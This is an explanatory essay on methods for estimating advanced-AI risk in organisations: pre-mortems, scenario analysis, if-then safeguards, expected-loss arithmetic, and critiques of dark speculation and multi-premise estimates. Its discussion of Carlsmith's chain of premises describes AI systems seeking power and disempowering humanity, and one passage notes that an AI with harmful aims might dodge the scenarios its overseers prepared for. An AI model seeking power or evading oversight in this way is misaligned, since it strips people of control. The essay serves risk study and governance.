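# Worst-case reasoning about advanced AI in organisations: pre-mortems, scenarios and pre-committed safeguards

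## What the three methods are and what they estimate

Organisations that build, test or govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to judge how large its risks are before most of the harms have happened. An AI company, for example, has few past cases to show what criminals might do with its next model, so its staff reason from imagined failures. They have three main methods. In a pre-mortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. In scenario analysis, they work out one or more specific chains of events, with the consequences and sometimes the probabilities. With a pre-committed safeguard, also called an if-then commitment, an organisation promises in advance to take a protective measure if a stated condition is met.

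An invented case, with made-up figures, can illustrate all three methods. A company has trained a language model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the company wants to start selling access next month. Programmers would use the model to fix their own code, but criminals might use it to break into other people's software.

### The pre-mortem

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem for ordinary business projects. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps. After the team has been briefed on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally keep to themselves for fear of seeming impolite. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out one new reason until the list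 is complete. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

McDermott (2023), who learned the method from Klein and uses it at the American research organisation MITRE, describes a later version that takes under half an hour. Participants get two minutes to write their reasons and another two to write what they themselves could do to make a fiasco less likely. They also leave with a list of early signs of trouble.

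The pre-mortem works mostly by making it easier for people to voice doubts they already have. At a class that McDermott attended, Klein handed out an agenda and asked for comments, and nobody spoke. When he then asked who had silently questioned it, hands shot up. Klein's own examples follow the same pattern. In one session, a man who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to already have a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. These are anecdotes from the method's inventor and one of his pupils, and they are separate from the experimental evidence.

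At the invented company, the leader says a year has passed and the release was a disaster. An engineer writes that a phrasing that got round the model's refusals spread within a week. A security officer writes that thieves copied the model. A manager writes that the team reading misuse reports shrank over the summer. A salesman writes that the filters were so strict that honest customers gave up on the model while criminals persisted.

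The company now has a better list of possible causes than it had that morning, but it doesn't know how probable any of them is. The leader told people to assume the failure had happened, so the fact that they could easily explain it is not evidence that it will happen.

### Scenario analysis

In scenario planning, planners take one item from the list and follow it through. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, describes the usual procedure. Planners choose an issue and pick out a few driving forces, meaning the events or trends that matter most to it. They combine these in every consistent way and write a story for each combination. Then they discuss the risks each story creates and how they would respond. Koessler and Schuett warn that there is little evidence that scenarios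 made this way come true, and that the result depends heavily on who takes part.

A scenario can be very specific. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reprints one from the American government's terrorism insurance programme, in which a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing from the southwest. Insurers had to estimate the damage to property, the interruption to business and the claims for injured workers. Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. One team would write the stories, insurance underwriters would independently assign probabilities and losses, and decision-makers would combine the results. They hope this would temper both complacency and overreaction. They support the design with a mathematical model but have not yet tried it.

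The most detailed version for AI misuse comes from the organisation SaferAI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start from a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to a given harm. They estimate the risk without AI, choose a measurable indicator such as a score on a standard test, ask experts how an AI system with that score would change each step, and combine the answers. In a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply this method to cyberattacks using four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

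Suppose the invented company does this for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 80 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Successful attacks per year | 20 | 60 |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $30 million |

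The model's contribution is the difference, $20 million a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines AI-enabled harm as volume × chance of success × harm per success with AI, minus the same product without it, added up over all the pathways to harm. An analyst who reported the full $30 million would attribute to the model $10 million of harm that would happen without it. The increase comes from attempts doubling and the success rate rising by half, while damage per successful attack stays the same, so a measure that slows attackers down could do more good than one that limits the damage from each attack.

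In practice, the SaferAI researchers ask each expert for a most likely value and a range. A computer then repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a spread of possible losses. In the cyber study, nine experts gave estimates for one scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between, and language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates in large numbers. The estimated risk with the best AI systems of the time was above the no-AI baseline in seven of nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

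### Frequency, severity and expected loss

Estimating a risk means answering three questions from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981): what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? A pre-mortem helps answer the first. Scenario analysis can address all three if the analysts are willing to give numerical estimates.

Frequency is how often an event is expected in a given period, and severity is how much loss it causes. Expected loss is frequency multiplied by average severity. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) calculates this for natural hazards. FEMA's *Annualized Frequency* divides the number of recorded events by the years of record, and its *Expected Annual Loss* multiplies that frequency by the value exposed and by the share of that value an event usually destroys. A place with no recorded landslides would have a frequency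 of zero, and therefore an expected loss of zero, even if its hills were steep. So for several hazards FEMA gives such places a small minimum frequency chosen by experts.

Another pre-mortem item in the company's file describes someone shutting down a regional power grid with the model's help. The analysts put the chance at 1 in 1,000 per year and the damage at $20 billion.

- Ransomware: 40 extra attacks a year × $500,000 = $20 million a year.
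- Grid attack: 0.001 a year × $20 billion = $20 million a year.

The two risks have equal expected losses but are otherwise very different. Ransomware losses are roughly the same every year, and insurers can spread them. The grid attack causes no loss in 999 years out of 1,000, but it has about a 1% chance of happening within a decade and could overwhelm whoever has to pay for it. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick call the common formula "probability times consequence" misleading. They want the whole curve, which shows the chance of exceeding each size of loss. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, in a 2025 paper for the Hoover Institution, likewise describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes.

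Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, a degree of confidence. The 60 ransomware attacks are a frequency, which anyone can check against next year's count. The 1 in 1,000 for the grid is a probability that expresses what the analysts believe, and one more year of data would hardly test it.

A common mistake is to multiply the severity of one kind of event by the frequency of another. Planners often work with a reasonable worst case, the most severe version of an event that they judge plausible enough to prepare for. If the worst plausible ransomware attack costs $50 million, multiplying that by the 40 extra attacks gives $2 billion a year, which is a hundred times too high because the average attack costs far less.

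### The pre-committed safeguard

The first two methods give the company a list of causes and some estimates, but don't commit it to any action. If-then commitments do. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not ready. His example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer could release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching, and could store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

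A capability threshold is the capability that triggers the promise. A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy that sets such thresholds and the safeguards tied to them. Before testing its model, the invented company might write down what it will do if the model, working alone, takes over a simulated corporate network in more than half of its attempts. It would not release the model until it had a filter that outside testers had failed to get round, and it would then sell the model only to vetted customers, with the filter in place.

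Karnofsky sees an advantage in the conditional form, since people who disagree about whether the danger is near can still agree on what they would do if it came. This is true, but somebody still had to choose the threshold of "more than half". That choice rests on a view of how much harm a model at that level would do, and the company may never have written that view down. Murray and colleagues similarly complain in their cyber study that where developers measure only capabilities, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether it is enough. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a capability test measures a hazard, meaning a source of danger, rather than the risk. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner.

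### Errors of estimate and errors of decision

An overstatement is an estimate of probability or severity that was higher than was justified by the evidence available at the time. Complacency is an estimate, or a level of protection, that was lower than that evidence justified. Later events do not affect either judgement. Complacency includes protection because an organisation can understand a danger and still do nothing about it.

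Weather forecasters use a simple rule that separates estimating the probability of a harm from deciding whether to protect against it. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the harm is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a user whose precaution costs one tenth of the loss, and who should therefore act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. A grower with the same ratio would be right to cover the crop when the forecast chance of frost is 15%, even though there will usually be no frost.

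Suppose that selling only to vetted customers costs the company $10 million in a year and would certainly prevent the $20 billion grid attack. The cost is 1/2,000 of the loss. The estimated probability of the attack, 1 in 1,000, is twice that, so the severe safeguard is justified even though everyone at the company expects no attack. If the safeguard would stop only half of such attacks, its expected benefit falls to $10 million, which equals its cost. How well the safeguard works therefore matters as much as how likely the harm is. The rule minimises average cost over many decisions, so someone facing a single loss that they could not survive may sensibly pay more than it recommends.

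Estimates and decisions can go wrong separately. An analyst who put the chance of the grid attack at 1 in 100, when the evidence supported 1 in 1,000, overstated it tenfold but still recommended the right safeguard. A company that accepted the correct figure but released the model without safeguards was complacent. A company that spent $500 million to prevent the same attack paid too much, even if its estimate was also correct.

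If the company installs the safeguard and the year passes without harm, that does not show that the warning was wrong, though critics will say it was exaggerated. The safeguard may have worked, and a year without harm was the most likely outcome even without it. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) gives the example of the ozone layer. A critic cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never came, but governments had meanwhile agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible.

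Nor does it show that the warning was right, and a forecaster should not be able to use the point to avoid scrutiny indefinitely. Estimates of frequent harms can be checked. If the company releases the model without safeguards and ransomware stays at 20 successful attacks a year instead of rising to 60, that counts against its estimate. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason for using numbers at all, since reviewers have something definite to examine if a predicted tenfold rise in damage does not appear in the yearly figures. One year without a grid attack gives reviewers almost no evidence about whether the estimate for that risk was right.

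### Why advanced AI is hard to size

The most obvious difficulty is the shortage of past cases. The SaferAI researchers wrote at the end of 2025 that data on harms directly linked to AI were too scarce for them to validate their models properly. Carpenter and colleagues think a deeper problem is that some of the events that matter with advanced AI may be ones nobody has yet described, and analysts cannot assign a probability to an event they haven't identified. By contrast, when a regulator worries that a new drug damages the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, and are unsure only how likely the drug is to cause it.

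AI capabilities also change quickly, so an estimate goes out of date with the model it was made for. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that the changes could be fast and hard to predict. The SaferAI researchers try to keep up by tying estimates to test scores, so that a new model needs only a new score. This works least well for the hardest tasks, which matter most. In their cyber study, the experts' estimates of AI's effect spread further apart as the test tasks got harder.

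The company that assesses a model's risks usually earns money by releasing it. In the grid attack example, if the courts would make the company pay only $200 million of the $20 billion in damage, its own expected loss would be $200,000 a year, compared with $10 million for the safeguard. Its accountants would advise releasing the model without the safeguard, even if they estimated the probability of an attack honestly. If the company's wish to release the model also led it to underestimate that probability, its estimate of the loss would be lower still.

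Klein claims that a pre-mortem makes people who have invested too much in a project less inclined to press on regardless of the risks. That may well carry over to AI developers, but in the exercises he describes, the imagined failures hurt the organisations running the projects. An AI model can sell very well and still harm people outside the organisation that developed it. If the leader of the exercise announces only that "the release has failed", the staff may spend their few minutes explaining poor sales.

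## What probability theory says about harms that have not happened

If nobody in a company's pre-mortem thinks of a particular disaster, it adds nothing to the company's estimate of its expected loss, just as if the company had judged it impossible. Carpenter and colleagues built a mathematical model to show how much an organisation underestimates its risk by relying on past events, and what it gains by deliberately imagining disasters and estimating their cost, a process they call dark speculation.

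### Observed, imagined and unimagined events

Carpenter and colleagues' model divides all possible disasters into three groups: those that have happened, those that have not happened but have been described in enough detail for an expert to estimate the damage, and those nobody has thought of. They label the third group *solus Deus scit*, Latin for "God alone knows". A disaster moves from the third group to the second when someone writes it down, and from either group to the first when it happens. In the model, every disaster would eventually be observed given unlimited time, and speculation is meant to identify disasters sooner.

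The model treats losses as a compound Poisson process, a standard tool in insurance. Disasters arrive at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) per year, and the chance of one next year does not depend on how long ago the last one happened. Each disaster causes a loss of random size, averaging ξ (xi). The expected loss per year is λ × ξ, the same frequency times average severity as before.

Suppose a certain kind of AI-assisted attack would happen once every 50 years on average (λ = 0.02) and cost $50 billion each time. The expected loss would be $1 billion a year. For scale, the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* puts the insured losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $60 billion in current dollars.

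An analyst who uses only records would estimate λ by dividing the number of attacks by the number of years. If the true frequency is 0.02 a year, the chance of seeing no attack in ten years is about 82%. The analyst would then estimate the frequency as zero and have no losses to average. Even with a century of records, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.014.

Carpenter and colleagues deliberately limit the exercise to sudden disasters, leaving out slow, continuous losses. They also admit that real attacks tend to cluster, because one newly discovered weakness can lead to a series of them. Clustering does not change the expected loss if the average rate stays the same, but it makes the bad years worse.

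### The terrorism-insurance data call

The American government has carried out part of this process every year since 2017. Insurers pulled back from covering terrorism after the 2001 attacks, and Congress responded with a programme in which the government shares the losses. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) explains that insurers normally predict losses from past claims, but there have been too few terrorism claims to do this. So in an annual "data call", the Treasury sends insurers a description of an invented attack and asks how much they would have to pay under the policies in force at the time of the attack. The 2024 scenario was the Atlanta car bomb. The 2026 edition of the report lists Newark, New Jersey, for 2025 and Ashburn, Virginia, for 2026.

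Carpenter and colleagues break the Atlanta story into five elements, from the size of the bomb to the date and time. These details make the damage much easier to estimate, because an insurer can look up which buildings it covered on that date within 200 metres of the corner and which employers it covered downwind. When the Treasury asked about an attack in Las Vegas in 2023, the insurers' answers added up to about $4.3 billion. For Newark, they added up to about $1.5 billion.

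Insurers project losses for the data call but are not asked how likely the attack is. Dark speculation needs estimates of both severity and frequency, and the details that help with severity make frequency harder to estimate. The chance that a bomb of exactly that size will explode on that corner at 11 in the morning is practically zero. To get a useful λ, an underwriter must consider a wider class of events, such as radioactive bombs in large American cities, and then judge whether Atlanta is typical of that class. Carpenter and colleagues recognise the problem but leave open which details an estimate needs.

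The width of the class also determines whether a second scenario adds to the expected loss. Suppose the writers produce ten stories and the underwriters put the expected loss from each at $1 billion a year. The total is $10 billion if the stories describe ten separate dangers, but still about $1 billion if they are ten versions of one attack and the underwriters priced the whole class each time. An organisation that simply added up every story could therefore make AI look more dangerous by producing more stories. Carpenter and colleagues say that analysts can add events up only if the events don't overlap, but their own formulas for repeated scenarios within a category add the results in one place and average them in another.

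### What an analyst misses by not speculating

Carpenter and colleagues compare two analysts. Both know about the disasters that have already happened and have the same expected loss, O, from them. One, the speculator, also has a set of written scenarios, with an estimated frequency λ and average loss ξ. The other has no such set but may, with probability π, happen to think of the same danger.

- The speculator's estimate is O + λξ.
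- The other analyst's estimate is, on average, O + πλξ.
- The second minus the first is (π − 1) × λ × ξ.

Because π is less than 1, the result is negative, so the estimate of an analyst who does not speculate is too low on average. With λ = 0.02, ξ = $50 billion and π = 0.3, the difference is −0.7 × 0.02 × $50 billion, an underestimate of $0.7 billion a year. This is an average over many such analysts, of whom seven in ten would miss the danger completely and be $1 billion too low, and the rest would not underestimate at all.

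An analyst who catches 30% of these dangers underestimates the frequency of attacks, acting as if they came at a rate of 0.006 a year instead of 0.02, even if they know roughly what one attack would cost. They also underestimate how much losses vary from year to year, which matters to anyone who must keep money in reserve. If every attack costs exactly $50 billion, the standard deviation of yearly losses, a measure of how far they typically stray from the average, is about $7.1 billion at a rate of 0.02 and about $3.9 billion at a rate of 0.006.

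With several kinds of danger, the underestimates add up, which is one reason why Carpenter and colleagues recommend working on several categories in parallel.

Nobody has measured π, and the result depends heavily on it. If the analyst would have thought of 90% of the dangers anyway, the underestimate shrinks to $0.1 billion a year, and the exercise may not be worth its cost. Carpenter and colleagues think that even a modest π may be too optimistic outside organised speculation. They also allow π to rise over time, as people get wiser without any formal exercise, and conclude that speculation is most valuable early on. They generally advise speculating until another round would cost more than it is worth in better estimates, ideas for protection and flexibility.

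Several of the paper's formulas contain slips. In the derivation of the bias, π is the chance that the analyst detects a danger, but in parts of the appendix it is the chance of missing one. A reader who entered a 0.7 chance of missing a danger as π in the bias formula would put the underestimate at $0.3 billion instead of the correct $0.7 billion. The formula for an analyst who improves over time has a similar fault. For an analyst who can eventually detect 80% of dangers, it gives a first-round detection rate of 70% if they start at 10%, and only 50% if they start at 30%. Neither slip affects the basic bias formula, which follows from a subtraction.

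### Inflated estimates

An imagined disaster can also frighten people into an estimate that is far too high, which Carpenter and colleagues call hyperanxiety. They are especially concerned with "red line events", whose expected loss is so large that a regulator would prohibit or delay the use of AI.

Suppose the regulator's limit is $5 billion a year. The correct estimate for the attack is still $1 billion, but the underwriters are as alarmed by the story as its writers were. They put the frequency at 0.1 a year and the loss at $100 billion, which gives an estimate of $10 billion a year, and the regulator intervenes. An analyst who never speculated would have had a 70% chance of avoiding this mistake by not thinking of the attack. One overestimate is most likely to trigger intervention in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to average it with. If nine earlier scenarios in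 the same category had averaged $1 billion, the alarming one would raise the average only to $1.9 billion, well under the limit.

In the more hopeful case, anxious writers describe an enormous harm, but calm underwriters who had no part in writing the scenario judge it very improbable. This is the main argument for keeping the two jobs apart. A writer's task is to come up with something new and serious, and a writer who also supplied the probability would be judging their own work. An insurance underwriter has a reason to be accurate, since underpricing loses money and overpricing loses customers. Underwriters who only fill in a form about AI disasters, without selling cover, would not have that incentive.

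The mathematics supports the separation less than the argument does. Carpenter and colleagues assume, without explaining why, that the underwriters' estimate of frequency falls as the exaggeration grows. Their condition for the process to improve the estimate requires the change in estimated frequency to be greater than a positive number. But they have just defined that change as negative, so no underwriters could meet the condition as printed.

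To keep the expected loss from rising, the underwriters must cut the frequency by at least the same factor as the writers exaggerate the damage. If the writers exaggerate it tenfold, from $50 billion to $500 billion, the underwriters must cut the frequency from 0.02 to 0.002 to keep the expected loss at $1 billion. If they are sceptical but only halve the frequency, to 0.01, the expected loss rises to $5 billion, which is the regulator's limit.

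The condition for the pessimistic case is also faulty because it compares a probability with an amount of money. With the figures above and an earlier estimate of $1 billion, an analyst in the first round who counted in billions of dollars would check whether 0.7 is greater than 4, and the condition would fail. If they counted in trillions, they would check whether 0.7 is greater than 0.004, and the condition would hold, although the risk is the same. A regulator would do better to compare the expected loss with the limit, both in dollars, and to consider the chance of overlooking the scenario separately.

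Even with the formulas repaired, separating the writers from the underwriters could not remove every shared error. It prevents the writers from defending their story in person, but the underwriters still read the story before they estimate anything, and people tend to judge detailed stories too likely.

### When speculation gives a worse estimate

The formula (π − 1) × λ × ξ measures how far one analyst's estimate falls below the other's, not how far either estimate is from the truth. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the analyst who does not speculate cannot estimate the imagined risks better than the speculator can. When they allow for errors in the estimated losses, they assume that the errors average zero, so the errors make the speculator's estimate less precise but do not push it up or down.

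Without that assumption, the ranking can change. Suppose the true expected loss is $1 billion a year and the other analyst picks up, on average, 30% of whatever the speculator would report.

| Speculator's estimate | Speculator's error | Other analyst's average estimate | Error of that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion | $0.15 billion | −$0.85 billion |
| $1 billion | 0 | $0.3 billion | −$0.7 billion |
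| $1.54 billion | +$0.54 billion | $0.46 billion | −$0.54 billion |
| $3 billion | +$2 billion | $0.9 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| $10 billion | +$9 billion | $3 billion | +$2 billion |

If the speculator's estimate is correct or too low, speculating always brings the average estimate closer to the truth. If it is too high by more than about 54%, the average estimate without speculation is closer. In general, this happens when the overstatement, as a share of the true loss, exceeds (1 − π) / (1 + π). The less an analyst would have thought of unaided, the larger the overstatement can be before speculating makes the average estimate less accurate.

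For an event with no history, an error of 54% is small. Experts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and such errors do not average zero even if overestimates and underestimates are equally common. If half the experts give ten times the true figure and half give a tenth of it, their average is about five times the true figure. A frightening story may also raise the estimates of frequency and loss together. Suppose half the underwriters put both 50% too high and the other half put both 50% too low. The errors in frequency and the errors in loss each average zero, but the average expected loss is still 25% too high.

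Scenarios can also underestimate losses. In most years the data call leaves out liability claims, because insurers cannot reasonably predict who would sue whom after an attack. The U.S. Treasury cites an estimate that such claims made up 12% of the losses from the 2001 attacks, so this known omission probably makes the projected totals somewhat low. The advice to speculate still holds here, because an analyst without the scenario would estimate even lower losses.

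Carpenter and colleagues write that even biased speculation is better than none, provided it keeps producing new scenarios. That is reasonable when the bias affects which scenarios get written, such as when a team of programmers writes too much about hacking and too little about biology, but not when the estimates are biased enough.

A footnote in their paper describes a different danger, that people who know they have speculated may become overconfident and underestimate the risks nobody has imagined. Someone who has not speculated may suppose that those risks are very large. The comparison between the two analysts leaves out unimagined disasters because neither analyst can detect them, but either can still add a margin for them. Suppose that the imagined risks cost $1 billion a year and the unimagined ones $2 billion. An analyst who has speculated but adds no margin reports $1 billion.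 An analyst who has not speculated reports $0.3 billion plus a cautious margin of $2.5 billion, which is much closer to the true total of $3 billion. The second analyst was lucky, because no calculation could have supplied that margin.

AI may make this problem worse than it is for terrorism insurance. Carpenter and colleagues point out that an AI system with harmful aims might avoid the scenarios its overseers had prepared for and do something else. Completing the list of scenarios would then change which disasters were likely. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder for organisations to learn from one another.

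### The chance that the analysis is wrong

So far, the errors have been in the numbers that go into an estimate. The reasoning behind it can be wrong as well. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance only on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

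P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The first half adds just under one in a billion. The overall probability is a little over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

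A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The model may leave something out, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected a reaction involving lithium-7 and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, such as the mixture of imperial and metric units that destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999. In the invented company's ransomware estimate, a model error might be forgetting that defenders can also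 use the AI to repair their software.

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance of its destroying the Earth by creating a strange form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the physicists were trying to rule out. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did notice a flaw in the argument. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody could have been around to observe a planet that had not survived. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

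That outcome shows how much depends on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues call the most difficult term to estimate. Their example sets it at 1 in 1,000. If it were one in a million, the overall probability would be two in a billion, only twice the report's figure. The formula shows that a report's argument alone cannot justify an estimate of one in a billion, but it does not show that the overall probability is one in a million, so it would be a mistake to multiply every small probability by a thousand.

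Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, doubt about an argument could just as well lower the probability, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. For the same reason, doubt should lower an estimate close to 100%. It makes little difference to estimates in between, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. They also allow for doubt about their own argument: even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take the report's figure at face value, the remaining 10% would bring the overall probability to about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

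The estimates in AI risk work are usually much higher than one in a billion, but the arguments are much less reliable than those in particle physics. The invented company put the chance of a power-grid attack at 1 in 1,000 per year. If there is a 5% chance that its analysis is badly flawed, and a 2% yearly chance of an attack if it is, the probability rises to 1.95 in 1,000. That nearly doubles the expected loss, from $20 million to $39 million a year. The company would then have been wrong to reject a $30 million safeguard because the expected loss was only $20 million.

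A second, independent argument reduces this doubt. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. It included reasons to think that any tiny black holes would quickly evaporate, and separate reasons to think the Earth was safe if they did not. For AI, the difficulty would be finding independent arguments, since two teams that rely on the same capability test would both be affected by any fault in it.

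### Multiplying a chain of premises

Some estimates of AI risk consist of a chain of premises, each with its own probability. In the best-known example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will have permanently taken power from humanity, with the loss of most of humanity's potential. He gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities. The last two columns of the table show the result if the first five probabilities are each ten percentage points lower or higher.

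| Premise | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works, at a feasible cost | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
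| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

A ten-point disagreement about any one of these premises is small, and few people could defend choosing 40% over 50%. Yet the highest product is more than six times the lowest. A ten-point increase also matters more when the starting figure is low, since raising 40% to 50% increases the product by a quarter, while raising 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth.

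Carlsmith found this instability himself. Low and high values for the premises gave him results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had recently been thinking about. In May 2022 he said his overall estimate had risen above 10%. Raising each of the first five premises by about eight percentage points would be enough to produce that increase, so it need not reflect a dramatic change of mind. Step-by-step risk models in AI companies' documents are just as sensitive if someone multiplies the probabilities of the steps.

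Some critics, among them the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that long chains of premises make estimates too low. Forecasters are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If a cautious forecaster gives each of ten premises a 90% probability, the product is about 35%. If each deserved 99%, the product should have been about 90%. Anyone can therefore make a disaster look improbable by dividing it into more steps.

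People also find it hard to suppose that all the earlier premises are true. By the fourth premise, Carlsmith is considering a world in which companies have strong reasons to build these systems and safe ones are much harder to make. He says these conditions make serious damage much more likely, and he puts its probability at 65%. A forecaster who forgot the conditions and answered 20%, as they might for the world in general, would reduce the final estimate from 5.1% to 1.6%.

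The catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. For instance, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. The product of the six probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, if those probabilities are right. Carlsmith says he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. This addition corresponds to the second half of the formula that Ord and colleagues use, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Adding that chance makes far more difference to a one-in-a-billion estimate than to one of 5%.

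Short arguments have the opposite weakness, because readers can overlook how much must happen for a prediction to come true. Carlsmith also gives a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The third, that the misaligned systems in use will disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale, combines the last three rows of the table. A reader who gives it 50% gets a total of 11%, perhaps without noticing that the systems must first do enormous damage and that every attempt to stop them must then fail.

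His short version also comes to about 5%, but this is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent between versions and says he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would give the long version to one group of forecasters and the short version to another, with neither group seeing the other's premises.

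## Experiments on pre-mortems

Klein's 2007 article on the pre-mortem cited only one study, a 1989 experiment, and people still repeat the figure he took from it. Researchers have since tested the method on students, army cadets, engineers, game developers and language models. Most measured how confident people felt or how many problems they listed, and very few checked whether their judgement became more accurate.

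### The 30% claim

Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, according to *The premortem*, an online textbook chapter on the evidence. Klein described this as a 30% increase in people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", but the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their data do not support the word "correctly".

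The number of reasons a group lists does not show how useful those reasons are. Suppose one group at the invented company lists 10 reasons why the release might fail, and another group, which assumes that it has failed, lists 13. If the three extra reasons are fanciful, the second group has found no more real weaknesses than the first and has given the project manager more to read. If one of the three is the flaw that would have ruined the release, the exercise was worth far more than the time it took.

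Klein attributed the pre-mortem's effect to "prospective hindsight", which suggests that looking back from the future helps. The textbook attributes it to certainty instead, and when Klein later tested the method with two colleagues, they also named certainty as one of the causes. An event that has already happened is also certain, so an experimenter can separate the two explanations only by including people who explain an event that will definitely happen next year. Certainty is the better-supported explanation, so a leader who asks "what might go wrong?" leaves out what probably produced the extra reasons.

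### Confidence and calibration

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 influenza. They compared five conditions, including a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. According to *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. Veinott and colleagues attributed this to certainty and to the focus on reasons for failure. Their main measure, confidence, cannot show whether the plan would have worked or whether the students were overconfident to begin with.

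Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, came closer to isolating the cause. They showed 53 students an email in which a university's IT department reported a possible security breach and gave everyone five days to change their passwords or lose access to the network. The students rated their confidence in this plan from 0 to 100. Some then imagined that the plan had failed completely and explained why, some did the same for complete success, and the rest did an unrelated task. All of them then rated the plan again. Only the students who had imagined failure differed from those who had done the unrelated task. Imagining success also involves treating the outcome as certain and looking back on it from the future, so neither of these can have lowered confidence by itself without the students thinking about failure. The effect was large, but each group had only about 18 people.

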